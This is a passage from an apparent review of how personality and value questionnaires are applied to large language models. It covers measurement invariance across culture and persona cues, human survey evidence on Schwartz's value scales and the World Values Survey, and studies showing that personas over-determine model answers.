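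A model's answers sometimes vary too little to analyse. For *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a 60-item personality test without assigning them personas. At three temperatures, the answers to most items never changed. The researchers had to create variation by fixing the first answer at one of the five options and letting the model complete the rest. Sühr and colleagues' 2026 position paper describes a later run in which GPT-4's answers to 18 of the 60 items never changed across 100 repeats.

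Practical limits can also create structure in the answers. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, gave DeepSeek's chat model a 120-item test. It returned only about 50 answers, so they split the test into six requests of 20 items, then tested each of several personas 300 times. If each request starts a new conversation, earlier answers can influence later ones within a block of 20 but not across blocks. A factor analysis of the 300 repeats might then recover the six blocks rather than personality traits. Bai and colleagues ran no factor analysis and used the repeats to measure how stable each persona's scores were, which is a better use of them.

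### Paraphrases and personas

Varying the prompt allows items to correlate even when each has its own conversation. If μ₁(p) and μ₂(p) are the expected answers to two items under prompt p, then across a set of prompts:

Cov(x₁, x₂) = Cov(μ₁(p), μ₂(p))

All of the shared variation comes from differences among the prompts, so what the factor means depends on how the researcher made them differ.

Paraphrases are meant to have the same content. If two obedience items correlate across paraphrases, wordings that increase agreement with one also increase agreement with the other. Nguyen and Ahmad found that changing only the tone of the instructions could move a model a long way on the cultural map. If a combative tone lowered agreement with every obedience item, a factor analysis would find a clear common factor, which would be sensitivity to tone. It makes more sense to treat paraphrases as repeated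 measurements of one simulated respondent and average over them.

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) averages over prompt variants in this way and checks whether items for the same value receive similar scores. This check needs no group of respondents, but it cannot replace a factor analysis. Two items can both average 4 without their scores rising and falling together, and a model may answer them alike because it recognises the questionnaire.

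Personas are more promising because they differ in content that ought to affect values, but the researcher decides how they differ. Suppose a model agrees more with an item on obeying parents when the persona is old, and more with an item on obeying religious leaders when the persona is devout. If one researcher writes 50 old, devout personas and 50 young, secular ones, the two items correlate perfectly, apart from sampling noise. If another uses every combination of age and devoutness equally often, the correlation is zero, even though the model behaves the same way in both studies.

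Age and devoutness may go together more closely in one country than in another, so if the researcher gives each country a realistic mix of personas, the loadings may differ between cues even though the model treats any given persona the same way. Using the same personas under every cue removes this problem. A loading can then be read fairly clearly as how much an item's answer changes when the persona description implies more of the value. Metric invariance would mean that this change is equally large under the Japanese and the Egyptian cue. The result still applies only to that set of personas, and some combinations of traits may be much more common in one country than in the other.

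Variation taken from real people is less arbitrary. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) builds each persona from one person's exact answers to one questionnaire, then has the model complete a different one in a fresh conversation. In *Beyond Persona Prompting*, Milano and Marocco (2026) instead give a model numerical scores for five personality traits, drawn so that the traits correlate as they do in human data. The correlations between traits in the model's answers closely followed the human ones (r ≈ 0.95), but this is weak evidence about the model's own knowledge of personality because the researchers supplied those correlations. The fairly human-like factor structure of its answers to items outside the training set is more informative, because the model had to connect the scores to new questions.

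Even with good personas, sampling noise can mislead a researcher who compares item correlations across cues. Independent noise increases each item's variance but not its covariances with other items, so it lowers correlations without changing the unstandardised loadings. If a model's answers are noisier under one cue, the researcher may conclude that the items measure the value less strongly under that cue, when only the noise has changed.

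### Different models

When the respondents are models, two items correlate if models that agree more with one also agree more with the other. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models, one item per request, so earlier answers could not influence later ones. One component accounted for 47.1% of the variance in the questionnaire scores. It partly reflected how readily models claimed inner experiences and how socially desirable their answers were. A researcher looking only at obedience items could easily mistake a general difference of this kind for a difference in obedience.

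The same models answer under every culture cue, which violates the usual assumption that each group has different respondents. The appropriate analysis is a repeated-measures invariance model, like those used to survey the same people twice. Four items asked under two cues, for example, give eight variables. The researcher specifies one latent value for each cue and allows the two to correlate, because a model that scores high on obedience under one cue may well do so under the other. The errors for the same item can also correlate across cues. The researcher then tests whether each item's loading and intercept are equal under both cues. Personas that appear under every cue require the same analysis.

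Fifty models are a small sample for this. Even eight variables have 36 variances and covariances. The 57-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire under two cues would produce 114 variables, more than twice the number of models, so a researcher would have to test a few values at a time. Chen's cutoffs for changes in fit were for groups of more than 300. Missing answers reduce the sample further. In four of the 135 combinations of questionnaire and prompt that Plisiecki and colleagues analysed, fewer than five models gave a valid answer to every item. The models are also not fully independent. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of which developers derived from a handful of pretrained ones.

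Even in a large sample of models, invariance would show that the items work similarly under two cues for models in general, but a developer usually wants to know about one model.

### The dispute over factor analysis

Sühr and colleagues argue in a position paper that it is an "ontological error" to interpret a model's score on a human test as a human trait without first re-establishing the measurement model. Test developers choose and calibrate items for a particular human population, which doesn't include the model. Average scores similar to people's are poor evidence that the test still works. A model that always answers 4 on a five-point scale will score 3 on a trait if half the items are reverse-scored. Human averages on one widely used personality test range from 2.89 to 3.66, so this model would look like a typical person.

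The argument is sound for claims about human traits, but some of the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. If one person took a personality test 100 times with no memory of the earlier attempts, their extraversion would stay the same, so their answers would not show the factors on which people differ. We should therefore expect not to find those factors in 100 repeats of GPT-4, even if it simulated one person perfectly. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable.

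The 2023 experiments with 100 personas are a fairer test, and the models again failed to reproduce the human five-factor structure. But some of the failure may come from the personas. One was a vegan who practises yoga, meditates and works in marketing, and it is hard to tell from that description how anxious or organised, for example, the person is.

Bai and colleagues take the opposite view, calling it "both trivial and irrelevant" to use factor loadings or invariance to judge how well a model simulates personality. One of their reasons is that human groups often fail these tests too. They also compare factor analysis to a microscope and say the field needs a telescope, a tool that can show whether poor simulations are improving. They consider human questionnaires the right instruments because they want to simulate people, not discover a personality belonging to the model.

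They are right that invariance is a poor measure of simulation quality. A faithful simulation of Germans and Egyptians would reproduce the translation bias in the question on casual sex and so fail scalar invariance. But that bias would distort a comparison of German and Egyptian averages as much in the simulation as in the human survey. Human groups often fail the test, which is a reason to look for the biased items rather than skip the test.

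The telescope argument is less convincing. A pass-or-fail test hides gradual progress, but measures based on loadings can reveal it. Huang and colleagues also measured average variance extracted, which is the average squared standardised loading on a single factor. For people in countries outside the training data, one model's average error was 0.405 without training. Training the model on separate items reduced the error to 0.346, and their full method, which combines separate models of single items and of whole questionnaires, reduced it to 0.030. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė scored how closely each model's item correlations resembled the human ones. The best model scored 0.81 out of 1. A baseline that drew the answer to each item independently from the human answers scored only 0.011, although it scored 0.997 for its answer distributions.

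Bai and colleagues' method also relies on scores being comparable between simulated and human populations. They check whether average trait scores change with age in the same way in both. Matching those averages is a reasonable standard if the aim is only to predict questionnaire scores. But to conclude that the simulated people have personalities similar to those of humans, they would need evidence that the items measure the same traits in both populations.

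### Comparing a model with people, and one cue with another

Both sides of this dispute mainly compare models with people. The 2023 study stopped before any multi-group test because no model's answers fitted the human structure well enough, and *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024) describes the same obstacle. But someone who claims only that a model expresses more obedience under an Egyptian cue than under a German one needs the items to work the same way under both cues, and does not need the model's factor loadings to match those of people.

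Suppose the human loadings for four obedience items are 1.0, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, while the model's are 1.0, 0.3, 1.2 and 0.2 under both cues. Metric invariance fails between the model and people but holds between the cues. If the intercepts are also equal under both cues and the second cue raises the latent value by 0.5, the items rise by 0.50, 0.15, 0.60 and 0.10. A researcher who assumed the human loadings would expect rises of 0.50, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.35, and would probably blame item bias for the small changes on the second and fourth items, even though the shift in the latent value explains all four changes. Researchers comparing cues should therefore estimate the loadings from the model's own answers.

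Conversely, a model might reproduce American loadings under an American cue but not Egyptian loadings under an Egyptian cue. Its answers under the American cue would then be comparable with Americans' answers, but the difference between its American and Egyptian averages could be misleading.

Many studies make a third claim, that the difference between a model's cultural personas is about as large as the difference between the real populations. Similar country rankings are not enough to support this claim, because it also requires items that are comparable across the cues and between the model and people. Gonzalez-Bonorino and colleagues trained 16 country-specific versions of one model, using only whether each country's published scores on trust and five other preferences were above or below zero. The versions' trust scores had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the published ones. The researchers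 caution that such correlations do not establish measurement invariance, and it remained unresolved whether the model's scores agreed with World Values Survey answers from the same 16 countries.

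## What human surveys show about these value scales

The questionnaires that researchers give to language models don't work the same way for people in different countries. Survey researchers have mostly found that Schwartz's questionnaires have equal loadings but unequal intercepts across countries. Some have found that even the loadings differ for the World Values Survey.

### The short Portrait Values Questionnaire

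Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008), in *Bringing Values Back In*, tested the 21-item version on data from 39,596 respondents in 20 countries, collected in the first round of the European Social Survey (2002 and 2003). This version has three items for universalism, meaning concern for all people and for nature, and two for each of the other nine values. In every country, at least two pairs of values correlated too strongly to separate. After merging such pairs, the researchers could distinguish eight values in countries such as Denmark and Spain, but only five in Greece, Hungary and Slovenia. Of the 61 pairs they merged, 59 were neighbours on Schwartz's circle, so the difficulty was mostly in telling similar values apart.

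The comparison across countries used seven values, combining power with achievement, conformity with tradition, and universalism with benevolence. The configural model still had a CFI of only 0.879. Letting four items load on additional values raised the CFI to 0.914. For example, the item on being humble and modest was also allowed to load on the combined power and achievement value, where its loading was negative. These changes were chosen after seeing where the model fitted badly, so the result is weaker evidence than a good fit for a model fixed in advance.

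Requiring equal loadings across countries lowered the comparative fit index (CFI) only to 0.905, but requiring equal intercepts lowered it to 0.816. Davidov and colleagues concluded that researchers could compare how values relate to other variables across the 20 countries, but not average values across all 20.

RMSEA also indicates unequal intercepts once it is adjusted for the number of groups. Some programs make this adjustment, but the researchers' software, Amos, does not, so their reported RMSEA rose only from 0.012 to 0.016 at the scalar step. Adjusting their figures gives about 0.054 for the metric model and 0.072 for the scalar model, a rise of 0.018, which exceeds Chen's limit of 0.015.

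The model fitted smaller sets of countries better. For Denmark and Spain alone, the fit was acceptable once the researchers let the intercepts differ for five items, which covered modesty, proper behavior, equal treatment, loyalty to friends and success. On the latent scores, Spaniards scored 0.91 points higher than Danes on security and 0.42 higher on power and achievement, while Danes scored 0.40 higher on hedonism. Spaniards also scored 0.10 higher on conformity and tradition, but only two of that factor's four items still served as anchors, and a different choice of anchors might well remove this small gap.

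When a value can be compared between one country and each of two others, it cannot always be compared between those two. Davidov and colleagues could compare all seven values between Denmark and Spain and between Denmark and Belgium, but only five between Belgium and Spain. One likely reason is that the tests allow small differences, and two small differences can add up to a large one.

The items were more stable over time than across countries. Davidov (2008), in *A Cross-Country and Cross-Time Comparison of the Human Values Measurements*, added the survey's second round, from 2004 and 2005. Average values were again comparable only across smaller sets of countries, but within each of 19 countries, both loadings and intercepts stayed the same between the two rounds. This suggests that the intercept differences between countries have a lasting cause, such as translation or local customs,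 rather than reflecting chance differences between samples.

### The revised questionnaire in 49 cultural groups

In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (*Assessment*, 2021), Schwartz and Cieciuch analysed answers to the 57-item version from 53,472 people in 32 languages. They fitted a separate model to each of four broad sets of values: self-transcendence (concern for others), self-enhancement (power and achievement), openness to change (including independence and novelty) and conservation (including security, conformity and tradition).

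| Values | Groups | CFI, configural | CFI, metric | CFI, scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short version, seven values | 20 | 0.914 | 0.905 | 0.816 |
| Revised version, self-transcendence | 49 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.877 |
| Revised version, openness to change | 49 | 0.941 | 0.930 | 0.823 |
| Revised version, conservation | 49 | 0.940 | 0.933 | 0.865 |
| Revised version, self-enhancement | 49 | 0.941 | 0.923 | 0.803 |

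Schwartz and Cieciuch report metric invariance for every set except self-enhancement. The result for openness to change is borderline, because CFI fell by 0.011 and their limit was 0.01. For self-enhancement, RMSEA was already too high at the configural level. Letting the errors of two pairs of similar items correlate fixed this, but CFI then fell by 0.021 when loadings had to be equal. Scalar invariance clearly failed for all four sets, with CFI falling by 0.07 to 0.12.

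Some of this may be due to the samples. Most were convenience samples, and their average age ranged from 19 in Costa Rica to 46 in South Africa. Students and middle-aged adults might read an item about ambition differently even within one country. Schwartz and Cieciuch cite better results from an earlier test of an experimental version in a narrower set of eight Westernised countries. That test found full or partial scalar invariance for 10 of the 19 values across most of the countries.

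The self-enhancement model fitted worst in the Philippines, in Ghana and among Israeli Arabs. Across the 49 groups, its comparative fit index (CFI) correlated at 0.55 with the Human Development Index, a measure of income, health and education. Schwartz and Cieciuch speculate that people distinguish less between achievement, wealth and control over others where resources are scarce. Poorer translations or differences between samples could produce the same correlation. Whatever the cause, a faithful simulation of Ghanaians would probably separate power from achievement less clearly than a simulation of Germans.

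Schwartz and Cieciuch also say that metric invariance lets researchers compare value hierarchies, meaning which values people in each group rank highest, but this claim seems too strong. If a translation makes the three tradition items easier to agree with, tradition moves up that country's ranking even though the loadings are equal. Subtracting each person's average answer doesn't solve this, because it removes only a shift that all the items share.

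Some of the 19 values are also hard to measure reliably. Cronbach's alpha for humility averaged 0.47 and exceeded 0.60 in only four groups. If a model's answers to the humility items also correlate poorly, that is weak evidence of a problem with the model.

### The World Values Survey

The human evidence that values can be compared across countries is weaker for the survey behind the cultural map. According to Wightman and colleagues, Alemán and Woods (2016) found that the survey's value orientations lacked the configural and metric invariance needed for comparison outside advanced post-industrial democracies. In much of the world, then, the items may not measure the same latent values, which is a more serious problem than unequal intercepts. Studies that place a model's Egyptian or Indonesian persona on the map rely on comparisons that are doubtful among people too.

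Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, reached a similar conclusion about a related index. The political scientist Christian Welzel developed it as a refinement of self-expression values, one of the map's two dimensions. It combines attitudes to personal autonomy, gender equality, sexual and reproductive choice, and having a say in public life. In Welzel's factor analysis, all the loadings were above 0.5, but loadings can be high in pooled data and still differ a lot between countries. Sokolov found that the index was non-invariant across cultural zones and countries. He also found that it mixes value dimensions that relate differently to political outcomes such as effective democracy, so two countries could have the same score for quite different reasons.

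In slides titled *Establishing invariance of pro-choice values across countries in the World Values Survey*, Sokolov (2016) describes one component of the index, pro-choice values, as "more or less robust cross-nationally", unlike the others. This component measures attitudes to abortion, divorce and homosexuality on ten-point scales. But researchers dispute even these items, and their argument over the homosexuality item shows why they disagree about invariance in general.

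### Is strict invariance necessary?

Maassen and colleagues found in *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* (2023) that psychologists rarely test invariance and that violations are frequent. Either many published comparisons are doubtful or the standard is too strict. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues argue in *Non-invariance?* (2021) that the problem is overstated. *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (Bratt, 2025) reviews the exchange their article started in *Sociological Methods & Research*.

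Welzel and colleagues point out that invariance tests use individual answers, while comparisons between countries use national averages, in which random errors largely cancel out. They argue that averaging also solves the problem of non-invariance. But a difference in intercepts is a systematic error. If a translation raises everybody's answer to an item by half a point, the national average is half a point too high however many people answer. Averaging over items helps only if other items are biased in the opposite direction.

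They also question the assumption that a latent value causes the answers. An index can instead be a sum of parts that need not correlate. Bratt's example is alcohol consumption, where a researcher can add up beer and wine even if beer drinkers don't drink wine. Weak correlations between items are therefore not enough reason to reject an index. This argument could also apply to Hofstede's indices, since he treated culture as a property of groups. But comparing two countries' alcohol totals still requires a glass of wine to count the same in both, and comparing sums of value items has a similar requirement.

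A scale can fail an invariance test because respondents within a country strongly agree with one another, even if they understood the questions. If nearly everyone chooses the lowest option, answers hardly vary, and researchers can't estimate the loadings well. Kusano, Napier and Jost show this in *The Mismeasure of Culture* (*Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, 2025), which reanalyses data from 30 countries on system justification, the belief that one's society is fair and legitimate. Answers varied least in countries such as Serbia and Lebanon, where most people rejected the statements. When the researchers grouped countries by how much answers varied, only the group with the most variation, which included Britain and the United States, reached acceptable scalar invariance.

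Kusano and colleagues suggest checking a scale's nomological validity instead, meaning whether it relates to other variables as theory predicts. They expected people in well-governed countries to see their societies as fairer. Countries' unadjusted scores correlated at 0.60 with the World Bank's governance indicators. Alignment, which looks for the simplest pattern of differences in loadings and intercepts, reduced the standard deviation of country scores from 0.70 to 0.14. It also weakened the correlations with governance and social mobility. Kusano and colleagues conclude that the adjustment removed real differences.

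The evidence for that conclusion is limited. Alignment classified 52% of the loadings and intercepts as non-invariant, about twice the conventional cutoff of 25% given by Kusano and colleagues. The aligned scores may have been poor estimates. If so, their weaker correlations provide little evidence about whether the unadjusted scores were unbiased.

Meuleman and colleagues replied to Welzel and colleagues in 2023. As Bratt summarises their case, a simple average also depends on a measurement model that assumes error-free items and complete invariance, so researchers who skip the test make these assumptions without checking them. Meuleman and colleagues also used empirical examples to show that relying on theoretically expected correlations can produce biased measures.

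*The mismeasure of comparability*, a commentary on Kusano and colleagues, supports this last point with a simulation. Differences in intercepts strengthened the correlations between countries' scores and outside indicators when the bias ran in the same direction as the construct, and weakened them when it ran in the opposite direction. For example, one system justification item states that the respondent's country is the best in the world to live in. People in rich, well-governed countries might agree because life there is comfortable, even if they think the system is unfair. This bias would then strengthen the correlation between scores and good governance. A strong correlation with an outside variable is therefore not enough to show that scores are comparable.

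Whether the item on homosexuality is biased is harder to settle with statistics. Kusano and colleagues describe a disagreement over Libya, where same-sex relationships are illegal and an overwhelming majority of respondents reject homosexuality. Fischer and colleagues (2023) regard the item as biased, because people may be unwilling to approve publicly of something illegal. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) reply that the law is part of the culture they want to measure. Which side is right depends on whether the score is meant to capture what people in Libya privately think, which requires separating attitudes from fear of the law, or how permissive public norms are, in which case the law's influence belongs in the score.

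Non-invariance sometimes changes the results very little. Bratt compared simple averages with scores that allowed for non-invariance, using questions on social and political trust from 546,954 European Social Survey respondents in 39 countries. The two kinds of score were practically indistinguishable at country level, though the simple averages could make the results look more precise than they were. In the system justification data, by contrast, the correlation between unadjusted and aligned scores was only 0.44. Researchers can't tell in advance how much non-invariance will affect their results, so it makes sense to calculate both kinds of score and report how much the conclusion depends on the choice.

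### The human baseline for a culture cue

Suppose a model answers the short Portrait Values Questionnaire as a Dane and then as a Spaniard, and its answers to the modesty item don't shift in line with its answers to the other items. The mismatch could come from a flaw in the model or the prompt. The model may also have reproduced a real difference in how people read the item, because the gap between real Danes and Spaniards on it also differed from what their latent values predicted. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher needs the human results for the same items and countries.

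For example, suppose the item's intercept is 0.4 points higher for Spaniards than for Danes, and 0.5 points higher for the model under the Spanish cue than under the Danish one. Most of the model's item bias then matches a difference found in people, and only 0.1 is left to explain. If people showed no difference, the whole 0.5 would need another explanation. In both cases the 0.5 is item bias rather than a value shift, so the researcher still has to exclude it when comparing cues. The human and model analyses should use the same anchors, because an intercept difference depends on which items the researcher assumes are unbiased.

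Passing the test is not always a good sign either. If a model answered the revised questionnaire under 49 matching cues and passed the scalar test, its answers would be more regular than people's. The model might, for instance, associate a country with tradition in general and raise its scores on every tradition item in proportion. The scores would then be a fairly clean measure of the values the model expresses, but a poor simulation of how people in that country answer.

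The baseline should also match the language of the prompts. Wightman and colleagues, for example, prompted their models only in English, while most people in the European Social Survey answered in other languages. A model given an English item with a Spanish cue is not shown the Spanish translation, so its answers can reflect a Spanish custom but are unlikely to reflect awkward Spanish wording. A human intercept difference caused by translation is therefore a poor standard for judging answers to an English prompt.

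The language of a survey question can affect how closely a model appears to match a population, even when researchers give no culture cue. Wightman and colleagues measured the distance between each model's answers and those of 50,116 respondents from the survey's eleventh round. If a translation shifted French answers by half a point, the model could look more or less aligned with the French without any difference in values.

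Human baselines can also go out of date. Bratt suggests that non-invariance probably varies from sample to sample, so a pattern from one survey may not reappear in the next. Davidov's results suggest more stability for the short questionnaire, but only over two years, and Davidov and colleagues advise repeating the invariance analysis with each new study. For a model tested now, the eleventh round, from 2023 and 2024, is a better baseline than the answers from 2002.

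Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, gave the revised questionnaire to 9,590 people in China and found that it consistently measured all 19 values. Their data could help a researcher judge a model's answers under a Chinese cue. Even with a sample this large, the researcher would also need American data and a joint analysis to judge how the model's answers differ between Chinese and American cues.

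Kusano and colleagues propose checking whether scores correlate with outside measures, which is harder with models. They acknowledge that this requires many countries, because with only Japan and the United States it would be difficult to tell which of many differences mattered. Studies with two culture cues have the same problem. Even with 30 cues, a model answering as a Dane could rate Danish society as fair based on training text about Denmark's government. Its scores would then correlate with good governance even if its training text contained nothing about how Danes answer the questions.

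## Factor analyses of model answers

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues' 2023 personality study did not go on to test for equal loadings or intercepts, because no model's answers fitted the human five-factor structure. Sühr and colleagues later noted that instruction-tuned models tended to choose the same option on items worded in opposite directions. This removes the negative correlations that would be expected between those items in a factor analysis.

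### Direct tests of invariance

Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues (2025) ran four studies for *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales*. In each, they told GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to impersonate about 300 British residents one at a time, and compared its answers with those of about 300 real residents. The prompt gave an age, a gender and, in three of the studies, an ethnicity, followed by the whole questionnaire. They used three wordings of the prompt and averaged the answers to each item.

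Two of the questionnaires already existed, one on noticing signs of climate change and one on confidence with digital technology. The other two were new, one on shame and guilt about using AI and one on anxiety about AI. The researchers built these from a factor analysis of simulated answers before surveying people.

| Questionnaire | Groups | CFI, configural | CFI, metric | CFI, scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
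| Climate change | Real and simulated | 0.894 | 0.853 | 0.762 |
| Digital confidence | Real and simulated | 0.953 | 0.937 | 0.906 |
| Shame and guilt about AI | Real and simulated | 0.980 | 0.972 | 0.961 |
| Anxiety about AI | Real and simulated | 0.962 | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Climate change | Simulated men and women | 0.827 | about 0.82 | 0.640 |
| Digital confidence | Simulated men and women | 0.954 | 0.953 | 0.932 |
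| Shame and guilt about AI | Simulated men and women | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.994 |
| Anxiety about AI | Simulated men and women | 0.972 | 0.970 | 0.967 |

In the comparison of real and simulated respondents, the climate questionnaire failed the first step of invariance testing and the digital one failed the second. The two new questionnaires did much better, and Cipriani and colleagues accept scalar invariance for both, although the fall in CFI for one was just over the 0.01 limit. They suggest that a model reads items in a standard way, so factors found in simulated answers carry over to people more easily than the reverse. Item selection alone may explain this, because keeping only the items that form clean factors tends to remove ambiguous ones.

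The comparison of simulated men with simulated women is closer to a study of culture cues, because one word in the prompt defines the groups. For digital confidence, requiring equal loadings barely worsened the fit, but requiring equal intercepts lowered CFI by 0.021, about twice the limit. Chi-square rose by 37 at the first step and by 273 at the second, with 19 added constraints each time. Cipriani and colleagues still count invariance across gender as supported for this questionnaire, although it fails their own rule, which requires both CFI and RMSEA to stay within their limits. RMSEA, calculated from their chi-square values, rose by roughly 0.014, just inside the limit of 0.015, so invariance would have passed under a more lenient rule that rejects it only when both indices fail.

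Most likely, some intercepts differ. This would mean that when GPT-4o-mini answers as a woman, its answers about certain digital skills are higher or lower than its other answers predict. Comparing the average digital confidence of the simulated men and women would mix these differences with any difference in latent confidence.

The meaning of the latent variable is also unclear. The prompts for this questionnaire specified only age and gender, so the simulated women were designed to differ only in age. The "digital confidence" factor may therefore largely reflect the model's association between age and confidence, plus any influence of earlier answers on later ones. The comparison with people is consistent with this interpretation. The researchers matched each simulated respondent to a real person of the same age and gender, and all six simulated subscales correlated most strongly with the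 same human subscale, problem solving (0.29 to 0.35), regardless of which skill they were supposed to measure.

The two AI questionnaires passed the gender test easily, but this may be because the gender cue barely changed the answers. If a cue changes no answers, the intercepts will be equal. Gender is often a weak cue. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed only the gender in a persona's profile, scores moved by an average of 0.06 human standard deviations across 37 models. Nationality can change answers much more, as JEV's half-point gap showed, so intercepts have more room to differ.

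No study in this section runs the full sequence of configural, metric and scalar tests with cultural identities as the groups. Cipriani and colleagues included ethnicity in most of their prompts, but each study had only about ten simulated Black respondents, too few to analyse separately. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tried to check invariance using the change in CFI, but dropped the check because the three-factor models did not converge reliably on the shorter subscales. The gender test is therefore the closest direct evidence on identity cues, and it comes from one small model.

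### Do the answers have the structure of values?

A researcher needs some evidence that the items share a latent value before testing whether their loadings are equal. Correlations among the answers provide that evidence.

Rozen and colleagues gave Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire to six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, 300 times under each of five prompts. They used the correlations among the 19 values it measures to draw a map that places strongly correlated values close together. They rotated this map to match the one for people in 49 cultural groups, then added up the squared distances between each value's positions on the two maps, so a perfect match would score zero.

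With no persona, the scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.92, depending on the model and temperature. The best prompt, which Rozen and colleagues call value anchoring, told the model to answer as a person who holds one particular value, such as "obeying all rules and laws". With this prompt, every model scored between 0.10 and 0.23. With personas built from demographic details, scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.75.

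Many of these combinations ranked the values in nearly the same order as people do, with rank correlations above 0.8, even where the correlations between values looked quite different from people's. A model can reproduce the order most people give, such as kindness above power, without producing individuals whose values are related to each other as people's are.

Value anchoring works because of how the models fill in the rest of the profile. The anchored value gets the highest score, its neighbours on Schwartz's circle get high scores too, and values on the opposite side get the lowest. Rozen and colleagues found that a sine wave describes this pattern well for most of the models. The circle then follows from simple algebra. Suppose a persona anchored at angle θ on the circle gives a value at angle φ the score

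score = a + b cos(φ − θ)

where a is the average score and b is the size of the swing. If the researcher spreads the anchors evenly around the circle, the correlation between the values at angles φ₁ and φ₂ is

r = cos(φ₁ − φ₂)

Neighbouring values then correlate at about 0.95 and opposite values at −1, which is a perfect circle.

The models produced the shape of each profile, which shows that they have learned which values tend to go together, but the differences between respondents came from the researchers' choice of anchors from all around the circle. The fit was about as good at temperature zero, where the 300 runs used only about 40 distinct prompts (some 20 anchors, each with two versions of the questionnaire). This doesn't guarantee that 300 personas from one country would differ from one another in the same orderly way.

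Of the five prompts, the closest to a culture cue gave the persona a title and a surname, with 60 names from each of five ethnic groups. Its scores ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 2 9B to 0.71 for Gemini Pro. Rozen and colleagues pooled the five groups, so we can't tell from these scores whether the values correlated in the same way for each group of names.

A model could answer a famous questionnaire by repeating published findings about it. Chulvi, Ángel Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond words*, tested this by having GPT-4o personas answer both an established scale of basic needs and values and a new one on which the model could not draw on prior knowledge. The answers were reasonably consistent on both. Chulvi and colleagues conclude that the model has "implicit theories" about how people with given characteristics would respond. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's results are also evidence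 against simple recall. Their models could reproduce at most 4.7% of the Lithuanian items nearly word for word, and the models that recalled more did not resemble people more closely.

A theory of how people answer is likely to be more regular than their actual answers, but it can still get the averages right. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) introduced the self-correlation distance, which can help distinguish a model that matches people's average answers from one that also matches how their answers are related. Libovický calculated the correlation between every pair of 143 World Values Survey questions, first across people in a country and then across repeated conversations with a model. The distance measures how much the two tables of correlations differ.

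A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that reasoned before answering best matched average American answers. Its average squared difference from Americans was 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1, similar to the differences between Western countries. But its self-correlation distance from Americans was 1.62. The largest distance between any two human populations was 0.95, between Americans and Iranians. All eight combinations of model and prompt for which Libovický reports this measure were further from Americans than Iranians were. If a culture cue changed a model's correlations by as much as real societies differ, the change would be smaller than the model's existing error.

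Libovický used small models without personas. All the variation came from sampling, and each conversation covered the whole questionnaire, so some of the correlations probably reflect carry-over from earlier answers. Overall, the correlations were stronger than in people's answers in six of the eight setups and weaker in the other two.

### Over-determination by the persona

Giving models personas does not remove the excess correlation between their answers. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, gave demographic personas to 28 models and compared their answers on 52 attitude items with the 2024 General Social Survey, a large survey of Americans. They measured constraint, which is how well a person's opinion on one issue predicts their opinions on others, and found it substantially higher in the models than in people. Accounting for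 the personas' traits reduced constraint far more in the models, so much of the excess came from the traits in the prompt. The models also overemphasised the main dimension of opinion and lacked some of the secondary ones.

In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) measured how much the persona determines each of a model's answers. They built 14,000 personas from real respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona listed 31 attributes: the person's country, nine facts about their life and their answers to the 21 Schwartz value items. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 other questions from the survey, and the researchers compared these answers with the real person's. They sent each question in a separate request so that earlier answers could not affect later ones.

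The 31 attributes predicted 19% of the variance in people's answers, 70% of the variance in Gemini's and 73% in GPT-5-mini's. Part of this gap arises because the models' answers vary less overall, so Suchecki and Florès also expressed the predictable variation as a share of the human variance:

explained variance = R² × (variance of model answers / variance of human answers)

By this measure, the persona accounted for 0.617 in Gemini and 0.468 in GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.192 in people. They call this over-determination, meaning that the persona determines a model's answers far more strongly than those of the people it describes.

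The most extreme case was a question on whether obedience and respect for authority are the most important values for children to learn. In both models, the persona produced more variation on this question than people's answers contained in total (1.22 against 0.23 for the predictable part in people). About two-thirds of GPT-5-mini's predictable variation came from one persona line about how much the person values doing what they are told and following rules. A finding that this line and the obedience question "measure the same value" would mostly show that the model can match two similar sentences.

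Over-determination also reduces the number of ways in which simulated respondents differ. Suchecki and Florès measured this with the participation ratio of the correlation matrix:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The λs are the matrix's eigenvalues, which describe how much variation lies along each independent direction. The ratio is 15 if the 15 questions are unrelated and 1 if all the answers move together. It was 9.67 for people, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini. If a model's answers to many questions depend on the same few values, those answers will move together.

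Random error in people's answers can't explain much of the predictability gap. For it to explain the whole gap, human answers would need a typical reliability of about 0.22, meaning more than three-quarters of their variation would be noise. Asking the model again doesn't restore the missing variety either, since variation between repeated runs of GPT-5-mini was only 12% as large as the variation in people's answers that the persona doesn't explain.

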